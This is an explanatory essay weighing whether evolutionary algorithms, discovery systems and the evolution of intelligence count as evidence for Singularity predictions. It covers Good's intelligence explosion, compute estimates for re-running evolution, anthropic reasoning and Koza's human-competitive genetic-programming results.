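# Do evolutionary algorithms and automated discovery systems support predictions of a Singularity?

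## The prediction, the systems, and what counts as evidence

The Singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. For decades, people who expect it and people who doubt it have cited the same programs as evidence. These include evolutionary algorithms, which vary a population of candidate solutions, score them, keep the better ones and repeat, and discovery systems, which are meant to find new concepts, laws, algorithms or experimental results.

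Enthusiasts say some programs design things as well as engineers do, and sometimes better. In a profile of the computer scientist John Koza, Popular Science (2006) called his 1,000 networked machines an "invention machine" and "computers that innovate". Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, counted at least 76 results competitive with human work, in fields including antennas, optical lenses and quantum computing circuits. Enthusiasts reason that if a program can out-design an engineer, it will in time out-design the engineers who write programs, and runaway self-improvement will follow.

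Sceptics interpret the same record as the work of optimizers. People chose each problem, wrote the scoring procedure and defined the possible candidates. The program then raised its score until it could improve no further within those limits. On this reading, Koza's 76 results are solutions to set problems, and none of them produced a system that was better at inventing.

The two sides mostly agree about what the programs did but disagree about what this implies, partly because "the Singularity" refers to several predictions that need different evidence.

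### What Good, Vinge and Kurzweil predicted

The mechanism behind most versions of the Singularity prediction comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good argued that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

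Much of this argument depends on the definition, since a machine that surpasses people at everything trivially surpasses them at machine design. The definition doesn't establish whether anyone can build such a machine, or how much each generation would improve on the last. Good guessed that it would be uneconomical to build a machine of merely ordinary intellect, but that if people could do that, they could fairly probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He also thought it more probable than not that the ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century.

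In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the word "Singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, a point at which we would have to discard our existing models of the world. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. His best analogy was with evolution. Natural selection tests changes in the world, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a comparable gap between themselves and us. He thought AI might bring this about, but so might computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain.

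The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the broadest version of the prediction in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. He defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He extrapolated from trends, estimating that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade and the power of information technology doubles about every year. He expected computers to pass the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's) by the end of the 2020s. In his account, growth rates stay finite, and the curve looks vertical only to people who have not merged with their machines. Kurzweil also treated technology as the continuation of biological evolution, in a single accelerating process from the first cells to the World Wide Web.

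"Singularity" refers to several different predictions. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, warned that Good's intelligence explosion is a different thesis from a general economic or technological speedup, though people now often use "Singularity" for the speedup. Eden, Moor and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, reviewed the literature and found no agreement on causes, timescale, or whether the Singularity is an event or a period. Acceleration and a break in history did recur in every account. Eden and colleagues place Kurzweil's predicted date around 2045. They asked their contributors what observation could refute or corroborate the hypothesis. Because the predictions differ, that question needs a separate answer for each.

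### Four claims

It comes apart into four:

- The *feasibility claim*: machines can reach human-level intelligence by means available to us.
- The *breadth claim*: machines will surpass humans across nearly all intellectual tasks, and not only in selected ones.
- The *self-improvement claim*: machines will improve the methods by which they themselves are made.
- The *speed claim*: those improvements will accelerate instead of dying away.

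As of December 2026, AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The claims depend on one another less than Good's short argument suggests. A broadly capable machine can improve its own methods, because machine design is one of the tasks it can do. But a program can speed up the code it runs on and still be useless at everything else. Self-improvement also doesn't guarantee rapid progress. If each round of improvement yields half as much as the one before, the machine can keep improving forever, but its total gain will never reach twice that of the first round. If each round instead yields 10% more than the last, the total grows without limit.

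Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in the pile. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago in 1942 had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky similarly laid out three positions on machine intelligence: a "fizzle", where returns shrink and progress stalls; a "combustion", where growth stays roughly exponential, as the world economy's has been; and an "explosion". Machines could improve themselves in all three cases, so self-improvement does not by itself imply an explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad uses the same distinction in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), where he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence and attacks the growth assumptions.

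Good's prediction depends on all four claims being true, so it cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. If each claim has a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones are true, then the probability that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41.

### An evolutionary algorithm worked by hand

The designer of an evolutionary algorithm must supply a way of writing down a candidate, a procedure that scores candidates automatically, and rules for making new candidates out of old ones. The scoring procedure is the evaluator, which researchers in the field call a fitness function.

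Suppose the candidates are strings of eight bits and the score is the number of ones. A person sees at once that 11111111 is the best string, but the program works only with the scores of the strings it has tried.

The algorithm might start with four random strings, 01100100, 10011010, 00010001 and 11000111, which score 3, 4, 2 and 5. It keeps the best two, 11000111 and 10011010, as parents. Crossover then mixes the parents by cutting both in the middle and swapping their right halves, which produces the children 11001010 and 10010111. Mutation flips a randomly chosen bit in each child. If it flips the seventh bit of the first child from one to zero, that child becomes 11001000 and its score drops from 4 to 3. If it flips the second bit of the second child from zero to one, that child becomes 11010111 and its score rises from 5 to 6. The parents and children together form the new population.

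In the second generation, the best two strings are 11010111 and 11000111. Their right halves are identical, so swapping them only reproduces the parents, and any new string must come from mutation. Suppose mutation flips the fifth bit of one copy and the first bit of the other.

| Population | Strings, with scores | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 01100100 (3), 10011010 (4), 00010001 (2), 11000111 (5) | 3.5 | 5 |
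| After one generation | 11000111 (5), 10011010 (4), 11001000 (3), 11010111 (6) | 4.5 | 6 |
| After two generations | 11010111 (6), 11000111 (5), 11011111 (7), 01000111 (4) | 5.5 | 7 |

The best string now has a one in every place except the third. At the start, only 01100100 had a one there, and the algorithm discarded it in the first round because its total was low. Selection acts on whole candidates, so the useful parts of a weak candidate are lost with the rest. Progress also slows as a string gets closer to all ones. Three of the eight possible flips improve a string with three zeros left, but only one improves a string with one zero left, so the last step takes eight tries on average.

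The run ends after that step because no string can score higher than 8. By choosing eight bits, the designer limited the search space, the set of candidates that the search can reach, to 256 strings. The designer's choice of evaluator determined what counted as better. Sceptics see larger systems as limited in the same way. Enthusiasts can reply that, even in this example, nobody told the program which bits to set, and that the same loop runs unchanged on a problem whose solution the designer does not know, provided that a computer can score the attempts.

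### Programs as candidates, and programs that discover

Genetic programming applies the genetic algorithm to computer programs instead of bit strings. It searches for a program that solves, or nearly solves, a problem without a person writing the solution. In *Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Algorithms*, Koza traces the method to the genetic algorithm that John Holland described in a 1975 book.

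The evaluator runs each candidate and measures its errors. For example, the goal might be a program that returns 1, 3 and 7 for the inputs 0, 1 and 2. The candidate (x × x) + 3 returns 3, 4 and 7, which is off by 3 in total. The candidate (x + 1) × 2 returns 2, 4 and 6, also off by 3. Crossover swaps a piece of one program for a piece of the other. Swapping the "3" in the first for the "x + 1" in the second produces two children: (x × x) + (x + 1), which is correct for all three inputs, and 3 × 2, which always returns 6 and is off by 9.

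Programs can also grow, unlike bit strings of fixed length. *Human-competitive machine invention by means of genetic programming* (Koza, 2008) lists crossover and mutation alongside operations modelled on gene duplication and deletion, and others based on the way organisms develop. The size and shape of the answer therefore need not be set in advance, and the search space has no fixed upper limit. The building blocks given to a run still limit what it can produce. With only x, whole numbers, addition and multiplication, a run can build polynomials of any length but never a program that sorts a list.

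"Evolutionary algorithm" refers to a method and "discovery system" to a purpose, so one system can be both. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, from around 1980, was a discovery system guided by heuristics, rules of thumb about where to search or what to keep, and it could change those rules. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, is both a discovery system and an evolutionary algorithm. It uses evolutionary search to find new algorithms, with a language model writing the variants. For the self-improvement claim, what a system produces matters more than the method it uses. A better search procedure might change how later searches are run, whereas a better antenna would not.

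### When a result bears on a claim

Good's paper also contains the means of testing his prediction. Good, an early advocate of Bayesian statistics, held that every practical inference should take in two things: the initial probability of a claim, and the likelihoods, meaning how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. A result supports a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The ratio of those two probabilities, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the result bears on the claim:

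odds after = odds before × P(result if the claim is true) ÷ P(result if the claim is false)

Suppose someone gives the speed claim a probability of 0.20, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A program then evolves a circuit as good as a patented one. Suppose the chance of that result was 0.9 if the speed claim is true and 0.8 if it is false, because a competent search with a good circuit simulator would probably succeed either way. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, so the new odds are about 0.28, a probability of about 0.22. The circuit may be excellent engineering, but it raises the probability of the speed claim by only about two percentage points. If the chances had been 0.9 and 0.1, the probability should have risen from 0.20 to 0.69.

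Failure would have been stronger evidence than success was. With the original figures, the chance of no such circuit was 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so the circuit's absence would have lowered the claim's probability from 0.20 to 0.11. A success that both sides expected can barely change anyone's estimate. The starting probability also matters, since a claim that begins at 0.01 needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach even odds.

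The ratio is specific to one result and one claim, so a single demonstration can be good evidence for feasibility and almost none for speed. Much of the popular argument overlooks this. Enthusiasts often treat a result that bears on feasibility as support for the whole prediction. A stalled program is evidence against the speed claim if that claim made stalling unlikely, but sceptics often conclude from it that machines will never surpass us.

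Counting results can also overstate the evidence. Koza's 76 results share a method, so they are not independent. Once the method has produced twenty good designs, most people expect a twenty-first whatever they think about the Singularity, so the later results have ratios close to 1. If all 76 were independent and each had a ratio of 1.125, their combined ratio would be 1.125^76, or more than 7,000, which would remove almost any doubt. A new kind of result would count for more if a person who rejects the claim had good reason not to expect it.

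Vinge tried to name observations of this sort in advance. He wrote that if the Singularity were not coming, hardware performance might level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work that kept it rising. This test has some value, since levelling off is more probable if machines cannot take over design than if they can. The signs he expected if the Singularity were coming are weaker evidence. They were that automation would reach higher and higher levels of work and that ideas would spread ever faster, and ordinary technical progress would bring both without a runaway.

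The probabilities in the ratio have to be estimated rather than looked up. The harder one to estimate is usually the chance of seeing the result if the claim is false. It depends on details that headlines leave out: how much of the answer the designers built into the representation, how many runs failed before one worked, and whether a much simpler search would have found the same thing.

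## The argument from biological evolution

The oldest evidence for the feasibility claim is biological evolution. Natural selection has no foresight and no theory of how minds work, yet it produced human intelligence. Engineers have some of both, so many people conclude that engineers should be able to produce intelligence faster. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes an early version of this argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1976 compared the situation to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people mastered it.

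The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did that, then we can produce human-level AI before long.

By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries. His phrase about mechanism and miracles means that anyone who thinks evolution had supernatural help, or an extraordinary amount of luck, has to reject premise 1. Anyone who thinks evolution's history was too long and complicated for us to copy has to reject premise 2. The objections that have mattered since are that evolution depended on luck and that reproducing it would take too many resources.

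Chalmers thought the argument made at least a prima facie case. He put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, though he said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

### Two versions of the argument

Chalmers's second premise hides a choice. Engineers might copy evolution's method, or they might take evolution's success only as a sign that the problem is manageable and solve it some other way. Shulman and Bostrom wrote out a separate argument for each. Both begin like this:

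1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution. Roughly, most planets with life also end up with human-level intelligence.

The *argument from problem difficulty* continues:

3. If the problem is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably solve it before too long.

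The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* needs only one more premise:

3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, the relevant work that natural selection did.

It follows that people will be able to evolve human-level intelligence on a computer.

Premise 3 of the argument from problem difficulty depends on optimism about engineers, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that this optimism must be justified by something other than evolution. If engineers can solve problems that would defeat natural selection, the argument is pointless, because it doesn't matter whether intelligence was hard to evolve. The argument is useful only to someone who trusts engineers to do about as well as evolution did but isn't confident that they will do far better.

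The argument from evolutionary algorithms replaces this assumption about cleverness with one about computing power, which one can at least try to calculate.

### The cost of re-running evolution

Most evolutionary algorithms spend most of their computing time evaluating candidates. To score a candidate brain, a computer has to run it and measure how it behaves. Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted neurons rather than organisms. They also left out everything before nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years ago, because engineers can power a computer with electricity and don't need to evolve a metabolism first.

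Insects make up most of the count. About 10^19 are alive at a time, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly (10^5), the total would be 10^24. This figure is deliberately high, because most small insects have far fewer neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied it by ten to allow for birds, reptiles, mammals and small aquatic animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. Humans before agriculture add almost nothing to the total, since together they had fewer than 10^18.

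The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much biological detail matters, which nobody knows. Computer scientists measure it in FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations a machine performs per second (a FLOP is one such operation). Shulman and Bostrom imagined squeezing a billion years of evolution into a run of one year, so the computer must work a billion times faster than life did. Multiplying 10^25 neurons by the cost of each and then by 10^9 gives these requirements:

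| Model of the neuron | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, electrically realistic | 1,200,000 | about 10^40 |
| Detailed model with many compartments | about 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper end agrees with their inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too small. It would be right only if simulating a neuron took a thousandth of an operation per second, and all of their models need more than that.

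Shulman and Bostrom wrote that a century of progress would not be enough, and the error makes that conclusion look slightly weaker than it is. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. At that pace, a century of progress multiplies speed by about 10^15, which would bring the K computer almost exactly to the printed lower end. With the corrected figure, their conclusion is clearly right, because reaching the lower end requires a factor of 10^18, which would take about 120 years, and reaching the upper end would take nearly 190.

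Computing for AI has grown faster than that trend, mostly because companies now spend far more on it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, puts the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at about 10^23 FLOP in total, and the growth of available training compute since then at 3.6 times a year. At that rate, a leading training run would use about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026. Spread over 100 days, that is around 2.5 × 10^19 FLOPS, or 2,500 times the speed of the K computer, but still more than fourteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below the lowest entry in the table.

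### Cotra's evolution anchor

The best-known later estimate is in Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written when she was a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra tried to predict when people could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the computation that training might require with several quantities from biology. The largest, the evolution anchor, is the computation performed by all animal brains since the first neurons.

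Cotra based her figure on nematodes, which are tiny worms. She assumed that about 10^21 animals of that size were alive at any given time and that each performed 10^4 operations per second, for a total of 10^25. Over the 10^16 seconds since nervous systems appeared, this comes to 10^41 FLOP. (Astral Codex Ten gives the anchor as 10^45, but Cotra's figure is 10^41.)

Her total is close to the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's range, where 10^34 FLOPS for a year amounts to about 3 × 10^41 operations. This agreement offers limited reassurance because it holds only for the model of a neuron that needs the least computation. With the most detailed model, their total is ten billion times larger than hers.

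Cotra did not expect anyone to need this much computation. She gave a weight of 10% to the evolution anchor, 80% to possibilities requiring less computation, and 10% to the possibility that even 10^41 FLOP would be too little. These weights assumed the algorithms of 2020. One reason she expected less to be enough was AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Its training took about 10^23 FLOP, which on her figures equals a hundredth of a second of evolutionary history. If engineers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals.

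Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that the anchor counts the computation done by animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. A reader replying to Sempere's post on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated that adding 4 × 10^24 FLOPS for the environment would leave Cotra's total roughly unchanged. Divided over the Earth's surface, that is about 10^12 FLOPS for every patch of ten metres by ten, comparable to a good graphics card and perhaps enough for detailed physics. Divided among the worms instead, it is only a few thousand operations per second for each. How serious the omission is depends on how finely the simulated environment has to respond to its smallest animals, which nobody in the exchange could settle.

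In 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt collected the objections in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* and noted how far each would move the total. Sempere's numbers for the environment leave it at 10^41, while simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules would raise it to 10^60. Another approach starts from the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun, which could have powered 10^45 operations at the physical minimum of energy per operation. Ahuja and Schmidt thought this figure far too high, since no animal computes so efficiently. They substituted the efficiency of the human body and got an upper bound of 2 × 10^40, a little below Cotra's figure. This bound applies only to the computing that animals can have done, so a re-run could need more if the engineers had to simulate the weather as well.

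In 2020, Cotra's central date for transformative AI was in the 2050s. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave it a 35% chance by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that the software-engineering predictions she had made that January already felt much too conservative. These changes did not come from new thinking about evolution. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the original error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected better training methods to add about 30% a year to what a given amount of computing could do, and they added about 200%. The evolution anchor mattered to her forecast mainly as a loose upper limit on the computing needed, and progress came with far less computing than that.

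### How much of evolution's work was wasted?

Supporters of the argument can answer these large numbers by arguing that engineers could skip most of what evolution did. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence. Brains use energy and take time to mature, so a cleverer animal often left fewer descendants. In dangerous surroundings, animals died before they could benefit from learning. Much of the selection went into arms races between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal, because it has no mechanism for recording failures.

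An engineer could select directly for reasoning, using short tests that get harder step by step, whereas in nature each test lasted a whole lifetime. Cotra adds that natural populations were probably far larger than the search required, since their size depended on how many animals a habitat could feed.

All of this is plausible, and Shulman and Bostrom accept that the savings would be large, but nobody can say how large. They write that the savings "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". In their least demanding case, which requires 10^34 FLOPS, saving 5 orders leaves 10^29, ten orders of magnitude above the training runs of 2026. Saving 25 leaves 10^9, and the K computer was already ten million times faster than that. In their most demanding case, saving 25 orders leaves 10^19, roughly what a leading company can now afford. The same argument therefore supports concluding either that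 evolving a mind was feasible decades ago or that it will remain infeasible for the rest of the century.

The most optimistic combination looks doubtful, since nobody has evolved anything close to human-level intelligence on machines that would be powerful enough if that combination were correct. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has asked why nobody evolves even ordinary large programs from scratch, and artificial-life runs, in which simulated organisms compete and reproduce, have not come near the intelligence of a crow. These failures are only moderate evidence against large reductions in the computation required, because perhaps nobody has yet found the right tests or environment.

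But then the result depends on how good the engineers are at designing tests. The argument from evolutionary algorithms was supposed to avoid any assumption about the engineers' cleverness, but it works only if their cleverness makes the search more efficient by perhaps thirty orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the argument could succeed and relied instead on the argument from problem difficulty.

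### Every civilization finds that it evolved

Both arguments still depend on premise 2, that intelligence was not hard to evolve. We cannot infer this from the fact that intelligence evolved.

Suppose there are only two possibilities. In the first, which Shulman and Bostrom call *Non-hard Intelligence*, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life evolve intelligence. In the second, *Hard Intelligence*, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life does. People who wonder about their origins exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so in both cases all of them will find that it did. Because of this observation selection effect, the probability of seeing that we evolved is 1 in both cases. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and our existence is not evidence for either possibility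 over the other.

Luck also affects how much computing a re-run of evolution would need. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, a reliable re-run would need about a million planets' worth of computing, which would raise Cotra's estimate from 10^41 FLOP to 10^47. That is the highest figure Ahuja and Schmidt list for corrections of this kind. If the odds are one in 10^1000, no computer will ever be powerful enough for a reliable re-run.

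Not everyone accepts that the ratio is 1. Philosophers disagree about how to reason from the fact that you exist, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main rules with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms and have to judge how the coin landed.

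The *self-sampling assumption* is that you should reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers who actually exist in some chosen group. Before looking at the room number, you think heads and tails are equally likely. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had a 1% chance of being there if it landed tails. Finding yourself in one of those rooms therefore makes heads a hundred times as probable as tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101.

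Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is also evidence that there are many observers. Before you see your room number, you think tails is a hundred times as probable as heads, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Seeing the number then shifts the odds towards heads by the same factor, so you end up at 50%.

The rules lead to very different conclusions about the evolution of intelligence. Under the self-sampling assumption, if the group is all evolved intelligent beings, the bare fact that we evolved is no evidence either way. Under the self-indication assumption, someone who began equally confident in Hard Intelligence and Non-hard Intelligence would come to consider Non-hard Intelligence 10^1000 times as probable, because it implies that many more planets have people like us. Even if evidence from fossils and genes had favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion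 trillion (10^24) to one, the odds would still be 10^976 to one in favour of Non-hard Intelligence.

Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will object to learning so much about biology from thought experiments about rooms. The self-indication assumption also has the hard-to-accept consequence that anyone who gives the slightest probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Someone who already accepts the assumption can rely on premise 2, but everyone else has to look in the evolutionary record for facts that the selection effect could not have guaranteed.

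### Octopuses, crows and hard steps

For us to exist, every evolutionary step that led to us must have happened at least once, but none had to happen twice or on a branch that didn't lead to us. When evolution repeats a step, that is evidence that the step is easy, even under the self-sampling assumption.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a small worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses independently evolved large brains, memory and tool use. The lines that led to crows and to elephants separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, and both produced clever animals. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without training. Learning, memory and tool use were apparently not the improbable steps in the evolution of intelligence, at least once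 nervous systems existed.

This evidence leaves it unclear how hard the earliest and latest steps towards human intelligence were. Nervous systems evolved only once, so they may have required extraordinary luck, and octopuses, crows and humans all inherited them. Some less visible feature of the common ancestor may also have helped, just as the eyes that evolved in many lineages all use light-sensitive proteins that already existed. Only the human line reached human-level intelligence, perhaps because the last steps were very hard, or perhaps only because the first species to get there occupied the niche and drove its rivals extinct. Octopuses may also have a kind of intelligence that can't develop much further, much as a chess program can't be extended into a general intelligence.

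The timing of evolution is also evidence, and some of it counts against the argument. The physicist Brandon Carter observed that humans took roughly 4 billion years to evolve, which is close to the length of time that the Earth can support life. He took this habitable period to be about 10 billion years, while Shulman and Bostrom, using newer estimates, put it at about 5.5 billion. There is no obvious connection between how long intelligence typically takes to evolve and how long a star lasts, so one would expect the typical time to be either much shorter or much longer than the habitable period. If it were much shorter, we would probably have appeared early, and we did not. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer, in which case most planets like ours never produce intelligent life.

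The same reasoning limits how many improbable steps there can have been. The economist Robin Hanson imagines people who each have one hour to open five locks by trial and error. Some of the locks would normally take ten or a hundred hours, and we hear only from the people who succeed. Their times on the ten-hour and hundred-hour locks look alike, because anyone who took the usual time on either ran out of time. They open the difficult locks at more or less random points in the hour.

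If *n* hard steps fall at random within a habitable period *T*, the chance that all of them are finished by time *t* is

(t ÷ T)^n

With *t* at 4.5 billion years and *T* at 5.6 billion, the chance is about 22% if there were seven hard steps, close to the 21% that Hanson calculated, so our arrival date would be unremarkable. With a hundred steps, the chance is about 3 in 10 billion. Carter, who used a longer habitable period, put the limit at three steps.

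So evolution did not depend on hundreds of separate, extremely improbable steps. It may still have depended on one, because the model estimates how many improbable steps there were but not how improbable each was. In the lock example, the winners spend about as long on a lock that would normally take a million years to open as on one that would normally take ten hours.

The timing is more useful for showing where the difficulty lies. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If six earlier steps were scattered over 4.5 billion years, the chance that any of them fell in that short a period is below 1%. Most of the difficulty, if there was any, lies much further back, and some of it may be in steps that engineers don't need to repeat, such as the origin of cells. Together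 with the evidence from octopuses and crows, this gives premise 2 what Shulman and Bostrom call "perhaps moderate support" under the self-sampling assumption.

### The argument after gradient-trained networks

Engineers built the capable systems of the 2020s by training neural networks with gradient descent, not by re-running evolution. Gradient descent calculates how to change each adjustable number in the network to reduce the error, then adjusts all the numbers together. An evolutionary algorithm gets only one score for the whole candidate, so it has to find which part to change by trial and error. Cotra regarded the evolution anchor as a view for people who expected our search methods to be less efficient than gradient descent. In practice, a system that used perhaps a thousand-trillionth of the anchor's computing could already write software and prove theorems.

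The argument from evolutionary algorithms is therefore of little use as a forecast. Its premise about computing power never came true, and progress hasn't depended on it. The argument from problem difficulty has done better, since engineers have made fast progress on a problem that evolution had solved. But people can now observe that progress directly, so evolution adds little evidence. Suppose that the evolutionary record has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of feasibility. It would move someone who started at 50% to 67%, but would move someone whom the existing systems had already brought to 95% only to 97%.

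The success of neural networks does not show that intelligence was easy to find, because the networks learned from enormous amounts of text written by people, whose intelligence had already evolved. One reader of Sempere's post argued that if training data can stand in for a complex environment, engineers need little extra effort to provide one. Another replied that recorded data does not respond to what a learner does, and that collecting enough data to make up for this might be impractically expensive. On either view, the success of a network trained on human writing is weak evidence about whether a blind search from scratch would succeed in any reasonable time.

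Human brains show that a physical system can have human-level intelligence, unless some non-physical process does part of their work. The objections about luck and resources don't weaken this conclusion, and neither does the selection effect, which obscures only how hard such a system was to find. But the feasibility claim also requires that we can find one by means available to us, and the record of engineering is now better evidence for that than the history of life.

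Evolution provides no comparable example for the breadth claim, since it has produced nothing that surpasses humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. For the speed claim, Chalmers relied on other premises. He used evolution only to argue that human-level AI will exist, and argued separately that people would soon extend it beyond the human level and that such systems would build far more intelligent ones. His crucial assumption, which he called a "proportionality thesis", was that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He acknowledged that the thesis would fail if returns shrank from one generation to the next. The history of life does not test it, because for almost all of that history no animal used its intelligence to design more intelligent offspring.

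## Human-competitive designs from genetic programming

Nobody has evolved a mind on a computer, but since the 1990s engineers have evolved circuits, antennas and controllers, some of which work as well as anything people had designed for the same purpose. Koza calls such results "human-competitive". The phrase sounds like a description of the machine, but in Koza's definition it describes a single result, which must meet at least one of eight criteria:

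- (A) It matches an invention that someone has patented, improves on one, or would qualify for a patent today.
- (B) It equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal once accepted as new.
- (C) It equals or beats a result in an archive that an internationally recognized panel of experts maintains.
- (D) It deserves publication as a new scientific result, whether or not a machine produced it.
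- (E) It equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people have made steady progress.
- (F) It equals or beats a result that counted as an achievement in its field at the time of its discovery.
- (G) It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field.
- (H) It wins, or holds its own in, a regulated competition against people or against programs that people wrote.

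The criteria rely on standards from outside AI research. Koza's web page *Definition of “Human-Competitive”* explains that a result doesn't qualify merely because researchers in machine intelligence find it interesting.

Some of the criteria for a "human-competitive" result are easier to meet than the name suggests. Criterion F includes rediscoveries, so a filter that George Campbell patented in 1917 counted when a program found it again in 1996. Under criterion H, Koza counted a soccer program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs at the 1998 RoboCup.

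More importantly, every criterion compares outputs on one problem, and none measures what else the system can do or how much work people did to prepare the problem. The criteria can therefore establish that a design is competitive, but not that the machine's intelligence is. By a similar standard, a pocket calculator is competitive with the best human arithmeticians. Koza sometimes applies the term "human-competitive" to the machine as well as its results. In the abstract of the 2003 talk *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Programming*, he writes that the method "now routinely delivers high-return human-competitive machine intelligence".

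### How a circuit evolves

Genetic programming evolves programs, not circuits. In *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza, Bennett and colleagues therefore evolved instructions for building circuits. One task was to design a lowpass filter, which lets through signals below 1,000 Hz and blocks those above 2,000 Hz.

Every candidate circuit grows from the same "embryo", which has an input, an output, two fixed resistors and some modifiable wire. A tree of instructions determines how it grows. One instruction might turn a piece of wire into a capacitor, and a few arithmetic operations on a side branch set the capacitor's value. Others copy a component in series or in parallel, connect distant points, or stop growth at that spot. The computer carries out the instructions from the top of the tree down until the circuit is complete.

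A branch usually builds one local area of the circuit, so swapping branches in crossover can move a useful group of components into a new circuit intact. But Koza, Jones and colleagues found in *Toward Automated Design of Industrial-Strength Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* that moving a branch almost always scrambled long-distance connections, so that crossover became little better than random mutation.

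To score a candidate, the system passes the finished circuit to SPICE, a standard simulator with 217,000 lines of code, which calculates the output voltage at 101 frequencies. The ideal output is 1 volt at the 61 frequencies up to 1,000 Hz and 0 volts at the 35 frequencies from 2,000 Hz upwards. The five in between don't count. The score is a weighted sum of the errors, so lower is better:

score = sum of (weight × distance from the ideal voltage)

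The weight is 1 for an error within the tolerance and 10 for a larger one. Below 1,000 Hz the tolerance is 0.03 volts. An output of 0.98 volts therefore adds 0.02 to the score, while an output of 0.96 volts adds 10 × 0.04 = 0.4.

The population was 640,000 circuits, spread over 64 processors. SPICE could not simulate most of the random circuits in the first generation, and these received a penalty score of 100 million. The best circuit of that generation had a single capacitor, which weakened the high frequencies slightly. By generation 32, after about 21 million candidates, one run had produced Campbell's design, a ladder of seven capacitors and seven inductors that met the requirement at all 101 frequencies.

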